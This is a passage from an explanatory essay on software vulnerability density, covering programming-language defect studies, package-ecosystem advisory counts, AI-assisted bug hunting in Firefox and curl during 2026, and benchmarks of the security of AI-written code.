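Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, repeated the analysis on the same data and found many errors. The data included 18 projects related to bitcoin, many of them copies that shared the same changes. Much of what was counted as TypeScript code was translations of menus and messages, stored in files whose names also end in ".ts". The earliest "TypeScript" change dated from 2003, years before the language existed. Cleaning the data left 708 projects and 1.4 million changes.

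Ten professional developers also checked 400 changes, with three of them reviewing each one. They judged that 36% of the changes the keyword search had labelled as bug fixes did not fix bugs, and that 11% of the other changes did. For example, the search had matched "fix" inside "infix".

Berger and colleagues then corrected for the number of comparisons. If no language makes any difference, 16 independent tests with a 5% threshold have a 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, chance of producing at least one false finding. After all the corrections, only four of the original 11 associations were still significant. The table shows how many bug-fixing changes the estimates imply for a project that would have four in an average language.

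| Language | Ray and colleagues (2014) | Berger and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Ruby | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Haskell | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Clojure | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The model's predicted ranges for individual projects overlap substantially even between C++ and Clojure, the two extremes. Knowing a project's language would therefore help little in predicting its number of fixes.

The two teams disagree about how much of the original result holds up. Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, say that the new analysis largely confirms theirs, since they had always called the effects small and possibly due to other causes. They argue that the correction for multiple comparisons was too strict, and that with a milder one, seven of the nine associations in a revised version of their study would remain statistically significant. They also re-examined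 12 of the changes that Berger's developers had rejected as bug fixes and concluded that ten were bug fixes.

Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019), in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, answer that the four surviving languages have no obvious feature in common, and that GitHub data cannot settle whether some languages are more prone to defects. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) uses different statistics on the same projects and reaches a similar view. It reports that the effect of a language varies considerably with the circumstances, so the question has no simple general answer.

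Berger and colleagues are right that the data cannot support a ranking of languages, but they are also poor evidence that languages make no difference. If a keyword search mislabels code changes at random, the errors usually make real differences look smaller, so the true effects could be larger than either team estimated.

### Why the two kinds of evidence can both be right

Android's experience and the GitHub studies conflict less than they seem to, because most bugs are not memory errors. Ray and colleagues classified only 5.4% of the bug fixes as memory errors. Berger and colleagues could not reproduce that classification and found fewer than half as many memory errors in the data, so the figure is rough. In two projects they examined, 5% of bugs were related to the language.

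Preventing memory errors can greatly reduce a program's vulnerability density while barely changing its defect density. If a language had prevented every memory error in Ray's sample, the number of bug fixes would have fallen by about 5%, which would be hard to detect in such noisy data. In Android in 2019, preventing every memory error would have removed 76% of the vulnerabilities.

The Android results are a problem for Buterin's original trend line, which measured bugs of every kind per thousand lines. That measure could have stayed almost flat while Android became much harder to attack, or fallen steeply because programmers made fewer harmless mistakes. Android does support his later claim that better languages are one cause of the decline in vulnerabilities.

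### Counting advisories by ecosystem

Another way to compare languages is to count the published vulnerabilities in their package ecosystems, the collections of ready-made libraries that programmers download. These counts are easy to obtain but also easy to misread. In its 2020 figures, GitHub listed 26% of its advisories under npm, the collection for JavaScript, and only 1.2% under NuGet, the one for Microsoft's .NET. GitHub warned that NuGet's low share "doesn't necessarily mean it's safer", because its vulnerability lists were limited and not machine-readable, unlike the detailed lists for other ecosystems.

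A single administrative step can also distort trends in advisory counts. After GitHub bought npm, it imported 738 npm advisories at once, which made up 24% of its database. GitHub left them out of most of its analysis because they would have dominated the trends.

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) combined advisories from GitHub and the security company Snyk into a set of 31,267 vulnerability reports from 2017 to January 2025, affecting 14,675 packages in ten languages. The total includes 8,237 reports for npm, JavaScript's package registry, 1,719 for C and C++, and 1,435 for Rust. Taken at face value, these counts make JavaScript look almost five times as dangerous as C and C++ together, and Rust look hardly safer than C and C++.

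The counts do not support either conclusion. C and C++ have no common package collection, and all of their reports came from Snyk. Nearly half of the npm reports concern malicious packages, written to attack whoever installed them. A safer language would not have prevented these, because they are not programming mistakes. Reports of malicious packages across all the ecosystems rose from 38 in 2018 to 2,168 in 2024, so they also distort the trend. None of the totals is adjusted for how much code each ecosystem contains or how many people search it for flaws.

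The types of fault are more informative than the totals. Rust packages had 78 reports of memory being used after it was freed, compared with 135 for C and C++. So memory faults also occur in Rust outside Google, presumably mostly in unsafe blocks. Without line counts, these reports cannot confirm or refute Google's density figure, but they are a reason not to assume that every Rust project will match Android's record.

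Akhavani and colleagues conclude that open-source security is probably getting worse. They report that vulnerabilities grew by 98% a year (91% in another passage), while the number of packages grew by about 25%. As with the world's CVE total, more searching and more complete reporting could produce the same growth. Rust was the only ecosystem with negative growth, and they allow that this could reflect its lower popularity rather than its safety.

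Their other evidence is that the average vulnerability lasted 1,056 days at the start of the period and 1,956 at the end. Part of this increase is probably because the ecosystem got older. As in Rescorla's data, no flaw can be older than the software it is in, so the average lifetime rises over time even if developers find and fix new flaws just as quickly.

### Forecasting from a change of language

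A forecast based on a change of language has one clear advantage over a trend line, because the compiler will apply the same rules to code written next year, whereas a trend in past defect counts may stop at any time. But the forecast applies only to the faults that the new language rules out, and only to programs whose developers adopt that language.

Android provides an example of such a forecast. If all new Android code were memory-safe from 2025 and memory faults had an average lifetime of 2.5 to 4.1 years, the yearly number of memory faults would halve every 1.7 to 2.8 years, from 36 in 2024 to between 5 and 11 in 2029. If other faults stayed at 114 a year, Android's total would fall by about a fifth, from 150 to roughly 120 to 125. Most of the reduction in the number of faults has already happened, although the remaining memory faults may still be the most dangerous.

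The same calculation is weak evidence about the defect density of all software. Much of the world's C and C++ is in products whose developers are not switching languages, or in old devices that nobody updates, so its old vulnerabilities remain. AI could translate more of the C code into Rust, but owners would still have to install the new versions.

Like the projection of Musa's curve for OpenBSD, the forecast assumes that people keep searching for faults at the usual rate. A much better search tool could make Android's count jump for a year, but the faults would then disappear from the code sooner than the formula predicts.

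## Firefox searched by AI in 2026

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox web browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, because a much better search tool, using AI, had found many more vulnerabilities. Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had already been testing Firefox intensively for years, so if AI can find every vulnerability in a large program, Firefox should be one of the first programs to visibly run out of them.

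### From 22 vulnerabilities to 271

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. This implies that Mozilla fixed a little over 70 high-severity flaws that year.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the system that Mozilla's engineers then built to run such searches. In each job, a model searches one file. The engineers essentially tell it that this part of the code contains a bug, and ask it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. They began with Opus 4.6 and switched to Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave them early access. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview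 had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla also says how people found the other bugs it fixed in April. It splits 111 of them "roughly in third", so three of the figures below are approximate.

| How people found the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
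| Mozilla's system with other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods at Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about 345 of the 423 April fixes, or 82%. Without it, April would still have had about 78 fixes, roughly three times the usual number. Some of the outsiders were probably using AI too, since Mozilla says their reports had increased significantly in the preceding months.

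Mythos Preview found twelve times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show it was twelve times as good, because Mozilla had built its new system and learned to run many jobs at once between the two searches. Mozilla does not say how many jobs it ran with either model or what they cost.

### How old the bugs were, and how Mozilla checked them

Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports, chosen somewhat arbitrarily, and gives ages for two of the bugs, which had been in the code for 15 and 20 years. Another bug involved cells in web page tables that are set to extend to the bottom of the table. Firefox stored the number of rows such a cell covers in a 16-bit field, which overflowed if the table had more than 65,535 rows. The page that triggers this is tiny, but fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

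Several of the 12 were sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website in a separate process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one bug to take over that process and another to get out of it. When the model looks for sandbox escapes, it may rewrite the code that runs inside the sandbox, as though an attacker already controlled it. Most of the 180 high-rated bugs would not by themselves be enough to take over Firefox.

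Mozilla had previously tried reviewing code with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer models can also run the code, so they can drop a suspected bug if no test confirms it. Mozilla's staff then check each finding against known bugs, rate it and arrange a fix. Mozilla does not say how many findings were duplicates or mistakes.

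The ratings are deliberately cautious. Mozilla generally rates a bug high if a test produces certain symptoms, such as the use of memory that the program has already released, because it assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any such bug. It rarely tries to build an attack to check. This leaves more time to find and fix bugs, but some of the 180 may be impossible to exploit.

### The change in reported density

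Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in a month, 14 to 21 times its earlier 20 to 30. Firefox's size hardly changes within a few months, so the number fixed per line rose by the same factor. If Firefox had 25 million lines of code, for example, the rate would have risen from about 1 bug per million lines each month to 17.

True density cannot have risen as much as reported density. Mozilla's developers did not write hundreds of extra vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026, and some of those they fixed were many years old. In the identity that links reported and true density, the share found is the term that rose. True density probably fell in April, since Mozilla removed 423 vulnerabilities and presumably added far fewer.

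Mozilla grouped 316 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 under three CVE entries, one of which covered 154 bugs. An analyst who counted CVEs would have missed most of these bugs.

### "The defects are finite"

In *The zero-days are numbered* (Mozilla, 2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, draws an optimistic conclusion from the April search. He argues that attackers have long had the advantage because a browser is too large to defend completely and they need only one weakness. Fuzzing covers some parts of the code much better than others. Skilled people can find what fuzzers miss by reasoning about the code, but there are few of them. An attacker can pay one to spend months looking for a single bug.

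Mozilla says Mythos Preview removes this advantage because it can find every category of vulnerability that people can, at every level of complexity. Finding bugs then becomes cheap for everyone, including defenders. Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen. It does not expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of bug, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

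The April results do not establish that defenders can find all of Firefox's defects. That claim is much stronger than the claim that the number of defects is finite, which is easy to accept but would hold for 300 defects or 300,000. A model can find some bugs in every category and still miss most of the bugs in each. Understanding a bug that someone else has found is also easier than finding it, so people may overestimate what an elite researcher would have discovered alone. Any bugs too subtle for both people and Mythos Preview would not be among the 271.

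Two weeks later, Mozilla was more cautious, writing that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs and that its searches had mostly covered files and functions chosen by staff or by automated signals. The search that found the 271 vulnerabilities was therefore incomplete, even with one model.

### A program with infinitely many vulnerabilities

In the same month, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) published *Vulnerability Abundance*, which contains what they call a proof that software vulnerabilities are infinite. Spring had argued from the theory of computation that the supply is practically unlimited. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos instead wrote a program, the Vulnerability Factory, with 622 lines of C.

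The Factory starts with 11 functions, each containing one well-known kind of vulnerability. Every time it runs, it also writes a new module with five more, such as a space in memory that input can overflow. The details differ each time, so the space is 16 bytes long in the first module and 17 in the second. After k runs, the number of vulnerabilities is:

V = 11 + 5k

This exceeds any limit if k is large enough. It passes a million, for example, on run 199,998.

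The proof depends on how one counts vulnerabilities. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos count two as different if they are in different components or have different parameters, and they treat each new module as a separate component. They argue that the CVE rules require this, since someone can fix one module without touching the others. An opponent could reply that there are only five mistakes, which the Factory copies repeatedly. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos answer that OpenSSL and LibreSSL routinely get separate CVEs for the same kind of mistake.

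The proof also assumes that the Factory can run forever. A real computer would run out of space, and the counter in the C program stops after about two billion runs. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that the proof is about an ideal machine with unlimited memory, and that even the real program could produce about 10.7 billion vulnerabilities, far more than anyone could manage.

Little of this applies to a program of fixed length. The Factory's vulnerabilities increase without limit only because its code does. If each module had 50 lines, the total density would start at about 18 per KLOC and approach, but never exceed, 100 as modules accumulated. A single Firefox release has a fixed amount of code, so a developer could make separate repairs in only a limited number of places.

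Firefox's just-in-time compiler is a little like the Factory. It turns the JavaScript on each web page into new machine code, so one mistake in the compiler can produce faulty code on any number of pages. In one of the bugs that Mozilla published, the compiler wrongly removed the step that initializes some data. Mozilla counted this as one bug because one correction to the compiler fixes every page.

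The dispute over whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse is about whether people can find them fast enough to make a difference. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say that their result settles it, but it doesn't, because Geer's example compared six vulnerabilities with six thousand, and both numbers are finite. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos make a more useful point about OpenBSD, where people found vulnerabilities in the old code less and less often while new code kept adding more.

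### How the supply refills

Developers would need to search new code as fast as they write it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks in the autumn of 2026. Mozilla planned to have AI check every change to Firefox as it arrives, which would help a great deal if it works. But if developers added 30 vulnerabilities a month and the check caught 80% of them, six a month, or 72 a year, would still reach users, and attackers with a stronger model might find them.

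Repairs can introduce faults too. Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that whenever the project announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, an "army" of researchers uses AI to look for omissions in the fixes and for similar mistakes nearby. He also describes an AI report that had the problem backwards and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described.

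Mozilla also acknowledges in a footnote that if AI writes so much of a program that people can no longer understand it, bugs may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Mozilla therefore wants critical software to remain understandable to people.

### Estimating the total from two searches

The frog-counting method that Geer proposed for software, known as capture-recapture, could in principle show how many vulnerabilities are left. Suppose that one search finds 200 vulnerabilities, a second finds 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The second search found 30% of the first search's 200, so if it found the same share of all the vulnerabilities, the total is:

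total ≈ (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500

The two searches together found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different vulnerabilities, so about 210 would remain.

The estimate can be far too low if both searches tend to find the same easy vulnerabilities. The example below produces the same results as before, but the program has five times as many vulnerabilities as the formula gives.

| Kind | Present | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find |
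|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Hard | 2,400 | 120 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 2,500 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

The two searches missed more than 2,200 of the hard vulnerabilities, but they look thorough because most of their overlap comes from the easy ones. AI searches are particularly likely to have this problem because the models learn from much the same text and people give them similar instructions.

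The formula can also give an estimate that is far too high. If one team mostly searches the code that displays pages and the other the code that handles network traffic, they may share only 10 findings, and the formula then gives 3,000. This could happen with Firefox because Mozilla chose particular files to search.

No one has published the overlap between two independent AI searches of Firefox. Later searches can't provide it, because Mozilla fixes the bugs from one search before the next begins. A researcher could instead give a newer model the version of Firefox from before the April fixes and count how many of the 271 vulnerabilities it finds. The model's training data would have to exclude information about those fixes, because otherwise the model might locate the bugs from that data rather than by searching the code.

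### Later searches of Firefox

Without an estimate of the total, the best evidence is what later searches found. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high, and showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than people had thought.

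| Search | Vulnerabilities found | Rated high | Published effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 22 | 14 | Two weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, by April | 271 | 180 | None |
| GPT-6 Cyber, by November | At least 81 | 81 | None |

Firefox clearly still had undiscovered vulnerabilities in April. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs and spent months searching with the best models it could get, yet one more search found probably more high-rated vulnerabilities than Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added after April, but OpenAI's figures do not separate old code from new.

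The fall from 180 to 81 does not reliably show that the supply of defects was running low, because the searches used different models, tools and amounts of computing. The variant of frog-counting in which each hunt removes the frogs it catches would give an original total of 180² ÷ (180 − 81), or about 327, with 66 left after both searches. But that formula assumes equally thorough searches of the same code, so the estimate of 66 can't be trusted. Applied to the first two searches, the same formula gives an impossible total of 14² ÷ (14 − 180), or about minus one.

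Mozilla's releases do not show a clear decline either. A release in late September fixed 76 vulnerabilities (Antipov, 2026, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*). Firefox 158 fixed 77 on 13 October (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*), and Firefox 159 fixed 167 two weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

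These numbers are hard to compare with April's because Mozilla changed both its schedule and its way of counting. New versions used to come out about every four weeks, but Mozilla's list of security advisories shows one every two weeks in October and November, with smaller security updates in between. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, write that Mozilla has also stopped grouping internally found memory faults under one CVE. Each now gets its own advisory because the CVE rules may change.

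Firefox 158 and 159 together fixed 244 listed vulnerabilities in October, 42% fewer than the 423 fixed in April, but this comparison leaves out the smaller updates. Braun and Kerschbaumer do not say when the new way of counting began, so some of October's entries may cover several bugs each. The doubling between Firefox 158 and 159 could reflect GPT-6 Cyber's findings, the new way of counting, or both. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159. If all 81 vulnerabilities were fixed in that release, they made up three quarters of its high-rated ones.

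The severity ratings are more informative, because minor bugs should make up more of the total if searchers are running out of serious ones. The share rated high has barely changed. It was 66% among the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in April, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that it was 65% in Firefox 159, or 108 of 167.

### A smaller program with better records

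curl has only about 185,000 lines of C, but Stenberg estimates that devices and programs around the world contain some 30 billion copies of its library. It publishes far more about its vulnerability reports than most projects do. By mid-November, its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 0.44 per KLOC in less than a year. AISLE gives the same number, 81, for all the discoveries in the seven years during which curl paid rewards for them. The rewards ended in January 2026 because worthless AI-written reports had overwhelmed the maintainers.

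Such reports had practically disappeared by the spring. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that the quality was higher than ever (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Several well-equipped searches of curl found very little. AISLE recounts that on 11 May Stenberg announced that a search with Mythos had found a single vulnerability. Curl still had many more, and after his announcement prompted many other people to look, the next release fixed 18, a record for curl. AISLE found six of the 18. A security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, also spent a week on curl around the start of June and reported 22 issues. By 12 June the maintainers had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

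A low yield from one search, even with a very strong model, is poor evidence that few vulnerabilities remain. Other people who gave their models different instructions and tools found vulnerabilities that the earlier search had missed. This is also a reason to be cautious about Mozilla's claim that Mythos Preview can find everything that people can.

The release after the record one fixed only nine vulnerabilities because curl's maintainers, who needed a rest, had refused to accept any vulnerability reports in July, not because there were few left to find. The following release, planned for 14 October, had 22 fixes (Stenberg (2026)). One was for a vulnerability that curl rated High, its first since 2023. To anyone who did not know about the July pause, the sequence 18, 9, 22 would look like a temporary improvement in the code.

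The clearest sign of falling yields came in November, when Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service for important open-source projects, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one batch. The maintainers confirmed five, all rated Low, the least serious rating. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one to be completely wrong. Ordinary bugs therefore made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports that curl received earlier in the year.

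Part of the difference comes from a stricter standard. The maintainers had decided to stop treating the most far-fetched problems as vulnerabilities, such as those that arise only from a sequence of options that nobody would use. Some of the 36 would probably have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring.

curl's figures also offer a check on what safer languages could achieve. Stenberg counts 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities, or 17%, as mistakes that a language like Rust would probably have prevented. The share of memory faults in Android was 76% in 2019. Many of curl's remaining vulnerabilities must involve faulty logic, which is harder for a compiler to rule out.

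### Yield and effort

By late 2026, AI searches were still finding many vulnerabilities in Firefox and curl. Neither project records how much effort people put into searching, so we can't tell whether the searches were finding fewer for the same effort. If people put ten times as much effort into searching curl in 2026 and confirmed only a few times as many vulnerabilities, the yield per hour or per dollar fell sharply, even though the yearly total rose. The search of OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000, is one of the few with a published cost.

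Even if Mozilla ran the same model with the same instructions every month and found fewer bugs each time, that would show only that this model was running out of bugs it could find. A stronger model might raise the count again, as Mythos Preview did after Opus 4.6. Mozilla could still be right that the process ends eventually, but the results up to December 2026 don't show how many more generations of models that would take.

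In JavaScript, many objects share properties through a common object called a prototype. Researchers had found several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes in its more privileged part. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody can alter those prototypes by default, which meant it did not have to find and fix every such bug. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed. This is a rare case in which repeated AI attempts on a known weakness found nothing, though it is evidence only about the models Mozilla used.

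## Vulnerabilities in code written by AI

The historical figures on defect density describe code that people wrote. GitHub's five-year series, for example, ends in 2020. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) reports that AI was writing 25% of Google's new code by the end of 2024. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts AI's share at about half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. Trends in human error may not apply to AI-written code, and results from one model may not apply to its successor.

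Aitel and Geer complained that nobody had useful metrics to show whether code written by AI was safer or riskier than code written by people, or just vulnerable in different ways. Researchers have since measured vulnerabilities per task, per application, per change and per line, and these measures can move in opposite directions.

### Tasks that programmers first got wrong

Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI write it, with little human review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how secure the resulting code is, using a benchmark called SusVibes built from 186 real mistakes in Python projects. In each case, a programmer had added a feature with a vulnerability, which someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again, without mentioning security. They then ran one set of tests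 for whether the feature worked and another for whether the code had the old vulnerability.

Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a program called SWE-Agent, did best of the 12 combinations of model and program tested. It produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

The score does not show that AI writes less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that the original programmers had got wrong, so those programmers would score zero. The score also can't be converted to a vulnerability density, because the tests cover only one known flaw per task. The reference solutions average 175 lines, and a solution of that length could pass the tests and still have other vulnerabilities.

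### Newer models

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI coding agents, runs an extended version of SusVibes on new models. It asks the agents to follow good security practice but does not tell them which flaw to avoid. The company benefits if agents look insecure, yet its results show a large improvement. The table shows results for Anthropic's models, all running in Claude Code, from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). The last column is the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

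| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, Claude models produced secure solutions for more tasks almost entirely because more of their code worked. The share of working code that was secure hardly changed over that period, then roughly tripled by Opus 5. OpenAI's models also improved. In OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure solutions for 20.1% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra for 34.1% (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

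The agent software can matter as much as a new model. Fable 5.0 scored 19.6% in Claude Code but 29% in Cursor, another coding tool (Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*). The published fixes may also have been in the models' training data. Endor Labs removes solutions it judges to be memorised, which lowers Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4%. If it misses some memorised solutions, the real improvement is smaller than it appears in the table.

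Veracode, which sells code scanning, reports almost no progress in the security of code written by AI. On tasks that gave the models no security guidance, the average pass rate for security was 56% in 2026, up from 55%. This average covers more than 100 models, so it can stay flat while the best models improve (Constantin (2026), *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). In October 2025, GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of Veracode's 80 tasks and GPT-5 passed 70% (Veracode (2025)). A year later, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić (2026)) described progress as slow, with Claude and GPT-6 at the top of the ranking.

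### Two hundred applications on the public internet

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined whole applications. They collected 9,041 open-source GitHub projects that showed traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a website that builds applications from instructions. AI had written at least 90% of the lines in each project. Nearly all the projects were web applications, mostly in languages such as JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers then picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications running on the public internet.

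The researchers had AI agents audit each application four times, using two models with two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site. A flaw was counted only if two of the researchers then agreed that it was exploitable.

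This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, or about six per application, and two thirds were of High or Critical severity. Only 18 of the 200 applications had none. The most common problem was faulty access control, such as letting one customer see another's records.

Deng and colleagues found 0.41 vulnerabilities per KLOC in the AI-written web applications they audited. That is 62 times OpenBSD's reported density, but less than half the rate of about one CVE per KLOC that Blessing and colleagues found in OpenSSL. Neither comparison shows whether AI or people write safer code, because the programs do different things and the methods used to find vulnerabilities were so different. To find out, Deng and colleagues would have had to audit human-written web applications in the same way.

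### More lines for the same function

The same data show how density can mislead when programs differ in length. The third column below is the number of vulnerabilities per application divided by the density.

| Size of application | Applications | Implied average lines | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 lines | 15 | 2,500 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
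| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 6,400 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 11,800 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 56,000 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

Applications in the largest size group are about 22 times as long as those in the smallest and have six times as many vulnerabilities, so their vulnerability density is about a quarter as high. The largest applications therefore look safest by density, even though they give an attacker the most flaws to choose from.

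The auditing method may explain some of the fall. Each application got four audits regardless of length, so the AI agents may have examined each line of a large one less closely. Two outside researchers audited 20 applications and found nothing that the agents had missed, from which Deng and colleagues infer a miss rate below 15%. But because the sample was of applications, this figure limits only the share of applications in which such researchers would find something new, and human auditors may overlook the same flaws as the agents.

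AI can make programs longer because it writes code quickly. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a compiler project to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. Suppose a programmer and an AI each write a booking system with the same features. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Programmer's version | AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9 |
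| Vulnerabilities per KLOC | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The AI's version has 0.6 vulnerabilities per KLOC, 40% fewer than the programmer's version, but 80% more vulnerabilities in total. At that density, it would have fewer vulnerabilities than the programmer's version only if it were shorter than about 8,300 lines. If the AI then adds 15,000 lines of tests that contain no vulnerabilities, an analyst who counts those lines will report a density of 0.3 per KLOC, even though the booking system is no safer.

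Deng and colleagues had no human-written versions of the same applications, so their data cannot show how many extra lines AI uses. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of the top 1,000 GitHub repositories from 2022 to 2025, found that AI and people wrote different kinds of code. AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and other routine code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and the security-critical configuration. Routine code probably has few vulnerabilities whoever writes it, so a comparison per line would make AI's code look safer than it would if both had written the same kind of code.

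The share of files with a flaw depends on how long the files are, as it does for applications. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness.

### Asking for secure code

Asking for secure code can help a lot. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had one AI assistant write six web applications twice, adding a list of security requirements to the end of otherwise identical instructions the second time. Static analysis, tests of the running programs and manual checks confirmed 51 flaws in the first versions and 24 in the second. Every application had fewer flaws in its second version, and no second version had a flaw of High or Critical severity. Andročec calls the study preliminary because the assistant wrote each version only once.

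In a larger experiment, Deng and colleagues took 70 of their vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the AI introduced the flaw, and asked an AI for the same feature again. They did this three times for each vulnerability in each of eight set-ups, making 1,680 runs. The standard set-up used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models in that series, with a short request like one a beginner might write. Each of the other seven changed one thing.

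| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

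Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, even though the request did not identify the flaw to avoid. Detailed technical instructions raised the rate sharply, apparently because the agent followed them literally and relied less on its own judgement. The small gains from asking for tidy code or a self-review could easily be due to chance, since each set-up had only 210 runs.

The 25.7% is not the rate at which GPT-5.6 Terra writes vulnerable code, because the experiment used cases in which an AI had already written a vulnerability. Even the same AI might have avoided some of those flaws on a second try. In 22% of cases, three identical runs gave mixed results. The experiment also counted only the return of the original flaw or a similar one, so a run that avoided both could have introduced a different flaw.

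A separate AI review seems more promising than asking an agent to check its own work. The AI audits of the 200 applications found well over a thousand real vulnerabilities, and one of the auditing tools, Claude Code, had also built many of the applications. The audits took about 39 minutes of computing per application. But someone still has to sort out the false alarms, which made up a large part of the 2,125 candidate vulnerabilities, and fix the rest without breaking anything. When Zhao and colleagues told agents in the SusVibes tests what kind of weakness to avoid, the agents' code became more secure, but the share of solutions that worked fell by about 7 percentage points.

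### Changes to existing projects

Much AI-written code is added to existing programs, whose maintainers can review it first. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI-assisted programming reached partly conflicting conclusions. Most of those studies examined freshly generated code rather than whole changes submitted to real projects.

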